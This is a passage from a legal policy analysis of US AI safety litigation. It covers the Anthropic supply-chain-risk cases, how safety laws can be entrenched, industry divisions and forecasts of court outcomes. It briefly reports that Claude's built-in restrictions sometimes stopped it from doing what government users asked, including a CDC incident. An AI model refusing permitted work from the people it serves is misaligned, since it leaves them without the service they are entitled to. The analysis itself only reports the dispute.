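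The *Consumers' Research* challengers also objected that a private company calculated the charges. The Court accepted this because the commission stayed in control. Congress could use private AI auditors in the same way if an agency made the final decisions. A law that let the auditors decide which models could stay on sale would be riskier.

### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

US defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had raised no security concern about those terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

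That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

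Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations under two statutes.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has exclusive jurisdiction over the second. On 9 March, it sued in San Francisco over the first and asked the D.C. Circuit to review the second. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

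The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

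### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

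The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation. She also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei a day after the formal designation, telling him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. If Michael had thought that Anthropic might sabotage military software, he would have had little reason to keep negotiating.

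The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have led to the same result even without any public criticism. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and the private talks had stayed polite. She also noted that the measures covered agencies with no role in national security, and that Hegseth's announcement covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military.

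On due process, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a security risk and barred it from federal work. The case shows why a hearing can matter. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had deployed it. The government later dropped Michael's theory and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

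Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

### The appeals court's answer

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning that Anthropic had called for limits on military AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept trying to expand the relationship. In his account, the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential.

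The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. After that process, the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

The judges disagreed most about the statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this requires hostile intent. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, the majority read "manipulate" to cover skilful control for any reason.

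Under that reading, Claude's safety training became evidence against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

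Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without reaching the free speech claim. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she warned that the majority's reading covers any contractor able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

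The two rulings conflict partly because they covered different laws and actions. The statute in Lin's case refers to sabotage by "an adversary", which fits an American supplier badly, while the statute in the D.C. Circuit case says "any person". Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott, while the appeals court reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But the courts also disagreed about motive. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the refused contract term mattered, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed a security label to stop buying a product. Lin's account fits Michael's memorandum better.

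On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The prediction may be right, but three successful requests are weak evidence unless we also know how many failed, and full appeals courts rehear very few cases. A circuit split is also possible, because the government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

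### Whether the rulings help opponents of safety rules

Anthropic sued to defend limits that it considers necessary for safety, but a precedent protects companies whatever their reasons for resisting the government. Anthropic's supporters in court, which also had broader interests, included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and CCIA, which had challenged Florida's and Texas's social media laws alongside NetChoice.

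For example, if a future federal regulator ordered xAI to withdraw a Grok model the day after Elon Musk insulted the agency's head, xAI could use much of Anthropic's argument. The table shows estimates of how much each part of that argument would help a developer that opposes safety regulation.

| Principle | Possible use against a safety regulator | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment for criticism | Challenging an investigation or ban that followed the company's attacks on officials | A law that covers every large developer does not single out critics |
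| A hearing before blacklisting | Delaying an order to withdraw a model | No right to a hearing before a legislature passes a general law; an agency may act first in an emergency |
| Reasons that match the evidence | Overturning an order based on a mistake about how the model works | An agency can meet this requirement by testing the model first |

Both courts accept that the government may not punish its critics, although they disagreed about whether the Pentagon had done so. Lin's rulings on hearings and evidence matter most for a regulator that can inspect or license models, because it would often rule on one company at a time. They would be of almost no use to a company challenging California's SB 53, which places the same duties on all large developers.

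Anthropic also argued that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, but Lin decided the case without reaching that argument. A ruling on it could have set a much wider precedent. If a court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is protected expression, xAI could claim the same protection for how it trains Grok, and states would find it harder to require any particular safeguard. Both courts protected what Anthropic said about AI, but neither held that its training choices were speech.

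Anthropic's defeat could help governments that want stricter safety rules. If rejecting a contract term is not protected speech, California has a better argument for refusing to buy from developers that reject outside audits. The D.C. Circuit also accepted a hearing held after the government had acted, which would support an agency that had to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. But the same reasoning let the Pentagon exclude a developer for keeping its safety limits, and a future administration could use it against any supplier whose model refuses a task officials want done.

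## How litigation can protect or entrench safety rules

States have mostly gone to court over AI laws because companies sued them. States and the safety groups that support them also want the duties in laws like California's SB 53 to survive future elections as well as lawsuits. Winning in court does less to make those duties last than one might expect.

### Formal and functional entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment as making political change harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for making changes, such as the large majorities needed for a constitutional amendment. Functional entrenchment leaves repeal legal but makes it politically difficult, often by giving people a reason to defend the policy.

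One of Levinson and Sachs's examples is Social Security, the federal pension programme. President Franklin Roosevelt funded it from workers' wages, so workers felt they had earned their pensions, and he boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. They also imagine a coalition that wants strict climate rules to survive after it loses power. It could create a market in emissions permits, giving the companies that trade them a stake in keeping the rules. Illinois's audit requirement could have a similar effect, because auditors of AI developers would lose income if the state repealed it.

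A constitutional precedent entrenches a rule by moving the decision from legislatures to judges. Developers get this entrenchment if they win a First Amendment ruling, but if the state wins the same case, the legislature can still repeal the safety law.

### Why a win for the state settles less

A ruling that strikes down a law as unconstitutional also stops legislatures from passing similar ones, but a ruling that upholds a law leaves them free to weaken or repeal it. *Hammer v. Dagenhart* blocked federal limits on child labour for more than 20 years. *Jones & Laughlin* upheld the National Labor Relations Act in 1937, but it did not prevent Congress from cutting back unions' rights ten years later in the Taft–Hartley Act.

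If the Supreme Court struck down SB 53's duty to publish risk summaries, no state could impose that duty. A ruling upholding the law would not stop California from repealing it or Congress from preempting it. Defenders also have to win at every stage, because one injunction can block a law for years. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who supports California against xAI, told Transformer that repeated injunction requests could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models become more capable.

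A state's win can have lasting effects if other legislatures rely on it. The broad view of the commerce power in *Jones & Laughlin* later supported the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Similarly, a ruling that applied *Zauderer* review to safety reports would also protect similar laws passed later.

No federal ruling is likely to make a state regulate AI. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't generally oblige governments to protect people from private harm. State constitutions can offer more protection. California's, for example, bars the legislature from amending or repealing a law passed by ballot initiative, such as Proposition 12, without voters' approval, unless the initiative allows it. Safety groups could therefore propose an initiative to entrench safety rules formally. SB 53 lacks this protection because it is an ordinary statute.

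### Putting facts before the judges

In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down New York's ten-hour limit on bakers' working days, partly because it doubted that baking was especially unhealthy. Soon afterwards Oregon fined Curt Muller, a Portland laundry owner, for breaking its ten-hour limit for women. The National Consumers' League, a reform group, recruited the lawyer Louis Brandeis to help defend the law. Only about two of the 113 pages in his brief in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908) were legal argument. The rest collected reports from doctors, factory inspectors and foreign governments on the effects of long hours. The Court upheld the law unanimously and mentioned the brief in its opinion. Lawyers still call a brief of this kind a Brandeis brief.

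The method doesn't always work. Defenders of a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., filed a brief of more than 1,000 pages in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), but the Court found the material "interesting but only mildly persuasive" and struck down the law. In the 2011 video game case, California cited psychological studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court said they showed correlation at best. States that defend frontier safety laws could face a similar problem because most of the disasters those laws address have never happened. A state would have to rely on laboratory tests and expert forecasts, which might satisfy the Central Hudson test but would be less likely to satisfy strict scrutiny.

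California seems to have offered too few facts when it first defended AB 2013, its training-data law. In its appeal, xAI said that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest the state had asserted in the trial court, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology disputed that description and added evidence about health, privacy and child safety. For example, its brief cites a study that found images of child sexual abuse in several prominent training datasets.

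In another brief, AI researchers responded to xAI's argument that consumers care only about how well a model works. They argued that problems such as hidden personal data "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

This evidence shows that training data can be dangerous, but it is weaker support for the claim that a summary would help. Developers are unlikely to write that their data contains illegal images, but a summary that names the data's sources would let researchers compare them with datasets known to be contaminated. Appeals courts rely mainly on the trial record, so California should present this evidence to Judge Bernal if the case returns to him.

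### Drafting a law that can lose a part

Careful drafting can avoid some of these problems. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. They also suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that imply a product is harmful than about those that explain how it works. A recent Ninth Circuit ruling on California's climate disclosure laws partly fits this pattern. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

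A state could apply the same lesson to AI by requiring developers to list the tests they ran and the scores, instead of summarizing the risks. That requirement would be easier to defend, but the public might learn less from a list of scores than from a frank judgement about what they mean.

A severability clause like SB 53's limits the damage if one provision is unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make automated political calls to mobile phones challenged a federal ban because it exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but it removed only the exemption, so the consultants still couldn't make the calls.

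Judges don't always follow severability clauses. The coal law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* had one, but the Court struck down the price rules along with the labour rules because it thought Congress had meant them to work together. SB 53's duties work separately, so a court that struck one down would be more likely to keep the others.

### Ending a case before judgment

New York City barred licensed handgun owners from taking their guns anywhere except to seven shooting ranges in the city. Gun owners challenged the rule, and in January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The city then loosened the rule and the state passed a new law, which gave the owners what they had asked for. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the Court held that the main claim was moot. Three justices dissented.

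The city avoided a precedent against it only briefly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but urged the Court to take another gun case soon. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the Court that autumn, and in 2022 the same association won *Bruen*, a much broader ruling than the first case was likely to produce. Amending a weak law therefore helps most when later cases will involve better laws or friendlier judges. Colorado's repeal likewise ended xAI's suit there, and nobody yet knows whether the next case will be easier for the states.

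After a rule is repealed, challengers can sometimes continue their case by asking for damages, even a single dollar. This works against cities, but states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so they can still argue that a repeal ends the case.

A state can also promise not to enforce a law against a company that sues over it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that California's choice not to promise this to xAI helped the company establish standing. A promise might have ended the suit, but it would have left xAI free to ignore AB 2013 and encouraged other developers to ask for the same treatment.

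Settlement is another way to avoid a ruling, and supporters who aren't parties can help pay for it. In 1989 the school board in Piscataway, New Jersey, had to dismiss one of two equally senior teachers. To preserve diversity, it kept Debra Williams, who was Black, and dismissed Sharon Taxman, who was white. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the board's appeal in 1997, civil rights groups feared a broad ruling against affirmative action, so they raised about 70% of the $433,500 that Taxman accepted to settle. In 2003 the Court upheld a law school's race-conscious admissions in a case with facts more favorable to affirmative action, though it effectively reversed itself 20 years later.

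A case settles only if the plaintiff accepts the offer. xAI could easily refuse if it wanted a precedent, and safety groups couldn't offer as much money as a favourable rule might be worth to it. A settlement after a loss is less useful to the state. In 2025, after the Ninth Circuit ruled for X Corp., California accepted a permanent ban on enforcing the disputed content-reporting requirements and paid about $345,000 of the company's legal fees. The appeals court's opinion remained a precedent, and xAI now relies on it.

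### The coalition behind California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed its brief in the AB 2013 appeal with 18 other organisations and ten individuals. The organisations include AI safety groups, the National Association of Voice Actors, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Tech Justice Law, which helped bring Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. The individuals include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against corporate monopolies, also joined a brief for the state.

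So many groups joined a dispute about dataset summaries because the outcome could affect other transparency laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, told Transformer that a loss could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency", including laws Congress might want to pass.

States also defend one another's laws in court. In *Brief for States of New York*, 24 states and the District of Columbia supported California's limits on personalised feeds against a challenge by NetChoice. They included Texas, whose own social media law NetChoice had challenged in the Supreme Court. Judges can't easily dismiss a law as peculiar to one state when so many others want the power to pass similar laws.

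An unexpected ally with relevant experience probably helps more than a long list of signatures on an amicus brief. In Grutter v. Bollinger, the 2003 admissions case, the Supreme Court cited a brief from retired military leaders who said the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps. California's closest equivalent to such an ally may be the Knight First Amendment Institute. But its argument concerns information about commercial products, so it supports AB 2013 more clearly than SB 53's risk summaries.

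### How rules last without the Constitution

Some statutes become almost as hard to remove as constitutional rules. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines the theory of scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, who call these laws superstatutes and trace them to successful social movements. No AI law has that status, but safety rules could become hard to remove in less dramatic ways.

Congress could set a federal floor, which would keep a minimum duty in every state even if California repealed its own law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade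 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. If the revised bill passed, opponents would need a new act of Congress to remove the floor.

Industry practice can also become a legal standard, because courts in negligence cases often judge a company's care partly by what its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the Second Circuit still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

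AI developers have already created some of the evidence a court would use. The California State Senate notes that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. If testing whether models could help with biological weapons became routine, a developer that skipped it would look careless to a jury, even if a court struck down the duty to publish the results.

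Governments can put safety terms in their contracts too. In the mid-1980s, when car makers were still resisting airbags, the federal government ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos fitted with them. The dormant Commerce Clause doesn't restrict a state when it acts as a buyer, so California could require outside audits of the models it buys. But a state can't use its purchasing to regulate everything a supplier does. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was punishing them for conduct that federal law already covered.

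Finally, companies that have paid to comply may lose interest in repeal. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants. The rule stayed in force while the agency redid its analysis. By 2018 utilities had spent about $18 billion on compliance, and their trade groups asked the Trump administration to leave the standards in place. The frontier safety laws cost far less to comply with, so this effect would be weaker.

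### A divided industry

AI developers disagree about what they want from the law. In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, California's AI safety bill (KQED, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, were then lobbying against it (OODA Loop, *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*). A month earlier, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules*, 2025). But Meta called SB 53 a positive step after California's governor signed it.

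OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and also asked for a federal law. Other parts of the industry were hostile, and a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois law (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that aligned laws in three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". TechNet, another trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

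Anthropic and the trade group CCIA disagree over federal preemption of state AI rules. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks. CCIA wants one national rule and estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

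Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't always please others who support it. In October, a leaked AI bill from the company provoked a backlash (Gold 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

These divisions weaken an industry campaign in court, but they can't stop one. If a developer claimed that SB 53's safety framework was an intolerable burden, California could reply that two of the developer's biggest competitors had supported a nearly identical duty in Illinois. That would be useful evidence about the burden, but it wouldn't answer a compelled speech claim, because a company keeps its right to stay silent even when its competitors are willing to speak. A trade association might also hesitate to attack a law that some of its members had endorsed. But xAI has shown that it will sue alone, and a single plaintiff can obtain a precedent that applies to everyone.

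### Objections to entrenchment

An entrenched rule can preserve a weak precaution. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Capitol News Illinois that the law's audits only check whether a developer followed its own framework. A company could follow a poor framework, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. If courts and customers came to treat passing an audit as proof of reasonable care, the law could make stronger measures harder to obtain.

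Rules can also become outdated, especially those based on a fixed amount of computing power. SB 53 partly deals with this by having a state agency recommend changes to its definitions each year, but the legislature still has to act on them. The same can happen to the reasoning behind a court victory. The Court upheld Oregon's law in *Muller* largely because it considered women physically weaker than men and in need of protection as mothers. Judges later used that idea to uphold laws that kept women out of jobs, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg's campaign had to overcome it.

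Another objection is that safety laws favour the largest companies. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* makes that criticism of SB 53 in its title. A California State Assembly analysis confirms that the bill changed to address opponents' concerns. A developer that already employs a safety team can meet the new duties more cheaply than a rival that has just reached $500 million in revenue. The objection is weaker for small start-ups, because the heaviest duties don't cover them. It would be stronger if a legislature lowered the threshold or required approval before release.

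The free speech objection is harder to answer because it applies even to well-designed safety laws. A ruling broad enough to protect SB 53's risk summaries would also help states that want to compel other kinds of speech. A state that opposes abortion could require clinics to publish their own assessments of the procedure's risks and cite California's victory to defend the requirement. A ruling confined to facts about products on sale would reduce that danger, but it would also give the risk summaries less protection.

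## Estimating which claims will succeed and when

Lawyers, political scientists and gamblers have all tried to forecast Supreme Court decisions, and some have tracked their accuracy. Their results help show how much to trust a forecast about AI litigation. They did reasonably well on cases the Court had already agreed to hear, but most of the cases that could decide whether AI safety laws survive do not exist yet.

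### Legal experts against a statistical model

The best-known test is a contest to predict Supreme Court decisions that the law professor Theodore Ruger and three colleagues ran during the Court's 2002–03 term. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes one entry, a statistical model built from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. The model took six facts about each new case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kinds of party were involved and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and used something like a flow chart to predict each justice's vote.

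The other forecasts came from 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice. The experts predicted only cases in their own fields and could use any information they liked. Both sets of forecasts were made before oral argument.

The model correctly predicted 75% of 68 case outcomes, while 59% of the experts' individual predictions were correct. The two predicted the votes of individual justices almost equally well. The experts did worse on outcomes mainly because they misread Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. Using the experts' majority view on each case raises their accuracy to about 65%, depending on how ties are counted, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

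The model did not account for legal doctrine, which limits its use for predicting doctrine. In 2003 the Court decided two affirmative action cases from the University of Michigan. The cases were the same on all six characteristics the model used, so it predicted that Justice O'Connor would vote against the university in both. She voted against the undergraduate policy but voted to uphold the law school's. Forecasting which test applies to AI disclosures depends on legal distinctions like the one she drew between the two policies. The experts also did clearly better than the model on technical questions of court procedure, and procedure has decided many recent internet cases.

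*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) tested a more complex model on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, training it for each term only on earlier terms. The model predicted 70.2% of outcomes correctly. Guessing whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms was almost as accurate, at 67.5%, and the model did worse relative to this simple rule after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

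### Language models, crowds and betting markets

Language models have since improved on these scores. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained one on briefs, lower court decisions and argument transcripts from the 2010 through 2023 terms, then tested it on the next term. It predicted 82% of the cases correctly. FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people predict the Court's decisions, scored 76%, and always guessing "reverse" would have scored 73%. The Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the model got about five more cases right than always guessing "reverse" would have.

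The model's probabilities may be more useful than its guesses. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Stiglitz found that the model's probabilities for individual votes differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average.

*Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), by the founder of FantasySCOTUS, reports that its best players have correctly predicted up to 85% of cases. But these players were identified as the best after the results were known, so their accuracy partly reflects luck.

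Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, are more sceptical. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025–26 term. They concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' skill, because much of their accuracy came from knowing how the justices normally line up. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court then resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Newer models may do better, but human forecasters should watch for the same mistake in AI cases. The Court resolved *Moody v. NetChoice* narrowly, for example, by sending it back to the lower courts.

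Oral argument helps forecasters but can mislead them. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police demands for phone location data, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search (Feldman, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, 2026). Three commercial legal AI tools did better, forecasting a reversal before the decision (National Law Review, *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?*, 2026), but one case is very little evidence.

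The challenge to President Trump's tariffs was the biggest legal test for betting markets. By early February 2026, traders on Polymarket put the administration's chance of losing at around 75%, and a panel of experienced forecasters at Good Judgment put it at about 80%. The administration lost on 20 February. In *One Question, Two Tariffs*, Adler, who writes Good Judgment's questions, argues that the wording of the questions mattered more than the small gap between the forecasts. The president had imposed two sets of tariffs under separate orders. Good Judgment asked about each, while Polymarket asked whether the Court would rule for "Trump's tariffs". If the justices had upheld one set and struck down the other, Polymarket would have struggled to decide who had won. Questions about AI disclosure laws could have the same problem, because a court could easily strike down one duty in SB 53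 and leave the others in place.

### Predicting cases that nobody has filed

All these tests started from a list of cases the Court had already agreed to hear, as did Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), which compared human forecasters with language models. Once the Court has agreed to hear a case, the parties, the law and the legal question are fixed, and a forecaster mostly has to choose between two answers.

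Someone forecasting AI law in 2030 must also guess who will sue, over which law, in which court, and whether that law will stay in force long enough for a court to rule on it. For example, LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them developing more advanced models. A list of likely constitutional cases drawn up that summer would probably have omitted this suit. The companies could respond that an order to stop would restrain speech, so the first appeals court ruling on whether developing a model is speech might come from a suit brought by neither a state nor a developer.

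Settlements also change the mix of cases that courts decide. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that lopsided disputes tend to settle, so those that reach judgment should be close. Stiglitz found some support for this at the Supreme Court, where his model's estimates clustered a little above a 50% chance of reversal. The theory assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake, which is often untrue when one side is a repeat player that cares about the precedent. Whether or not the theory holds, the success rate of decided claims is a poor guide to the strength of claims that nobody has brought.

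### Base rates

The Supreme Court hears around 1.5% of the roughly 4,000 petitions it receives each year. Many come from prisoners without lawyers, and the share is nearer 4% for petitioners who pay the filing fee. The odds are much better when the justices show interest by asking for the Justice Department's view. David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell found in *An Empirical Analysis of Supreme Court Certiorari Petition Procedures* (2009) that the Court had granted about a third of such petitions. It has asked for that view in PhRMA's challenge to Oregon's drug price disclosure requirements.

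Once the Court takes a case, the side that lost in the lower court usually wins. Katz and colleagues found that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over the 35 terms before 2015, and Feldman puts the petitioner's historical success rate at 66% or more. So if xAI lost its Ninth Circuit appeal over training data and the justices agreed to hear the case, these rates would favour xAI, even though California had won in both lower courts.

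The table gives the time from complaint to Supreme Court ruling in seven cases whose rules now matter to AI developers.

| Case | Complaint | Ruling | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* | August 2023 | June 2025 | 1.9 |
| *NIFLA v. Becerra* | October 2015 | June 2018 | 2.7 |
| *Moody v. NetChoice* | May 2021 | July 2024 | 3.1 |
| *National Pork Producers v. Ross* | December 2019 | May 2023 | 3.4 |
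| *Sorrell v. IMS Health* | August 2007 | June 2011 | 3.8 |
| *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* | October 2005 | June 2011 | 5.7 |
| *303 Creative v. Elenis* | September 2016 | June 2023 | 6.8 |

The median for the seven cases is 3.4 years. The three quickest all reached the Supreme Court through a request for a preliminary injunction. Most cases never reach the Court, and this sample includes only those that did.

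Success rates are harder to find. Adam Winkler reported in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006) that federal courts upheld 30% of the laws to which they applied strict scrutiny between 1990 and 2003, but only 22% in free speech cases. So a developer that persuades a court to apply strict scrutiny will usually win the case. For speech claims against internet laws, the closest substitute for a success rate is NetChoice's recent record, which is strong in trial courts but weak on appeal. That record covers only one litigant and mostly concerns laws about children. An average success rate for preemption claims would be of little use, because each claim depends on the wording of a particular federal statute and Congress has not passed one on AI.

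### A worked forecast for safety disclosures

How likely is the Supreme Court to hold, by the end of 2030, that a disclosure duty in a frontier safety law must pass a stricter test than Zauderer review? Adler's warning about wording applies, so the terms need defining. The duty can concern transparency, safety frameworks or incident reporting, the three kinds that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies in the California, New York and Illinois laws. A similar duty in a later state or federal law also counts. The holding must come from a majority and concern such a law. A ruling on drug prices would not count, nor would an order that sends a case back without choosing a test.

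The percentages in the table and in this section's other forecasts are the author's estimates. Each percentage in the table assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Event | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or trade group challenges such a duty on free speech grounds by mid-2028 | 70% | 70% |
| An appeals court rules on which test applies by the end of 2029 | 50% | 35% |
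| The Supreme Court takes the case in time to decide it by the end of 2030 | 20% | 7% |
| The justices choose a test instead of deciding on narrower grounds | 60% | 4.2% |
| The test is stricter than Zauderer review | 70% | 2.9% |

The full multiplication is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.029, or about 3%.

A challenge is likely but far from certain. No developer appears to have sued over SB 53 in its first eleven months, and several of the largest have endorsed such laws. But xAI has sued three states without waiting for anyone else, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

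After that, several things can still keep a court from ruling on the test. The legislature might amend the law, Congress might preempt it, or the state might promise not to enforce it. The appeals court might also rule only on delay or harm, as the Eighth Circuit could in the Minnesota image case.

The 20% chance of Supreme Court review is far above the ordinary rate because a dispute over AI safety laws would be important and the circuits might disagree. It is below the one-third rate for petitions on which the Court asks for the government's view, mainly because the Court would have little time to take the case. The justices usually finish a term's cases by early July, so they would probably have to accept this one by January 2030.

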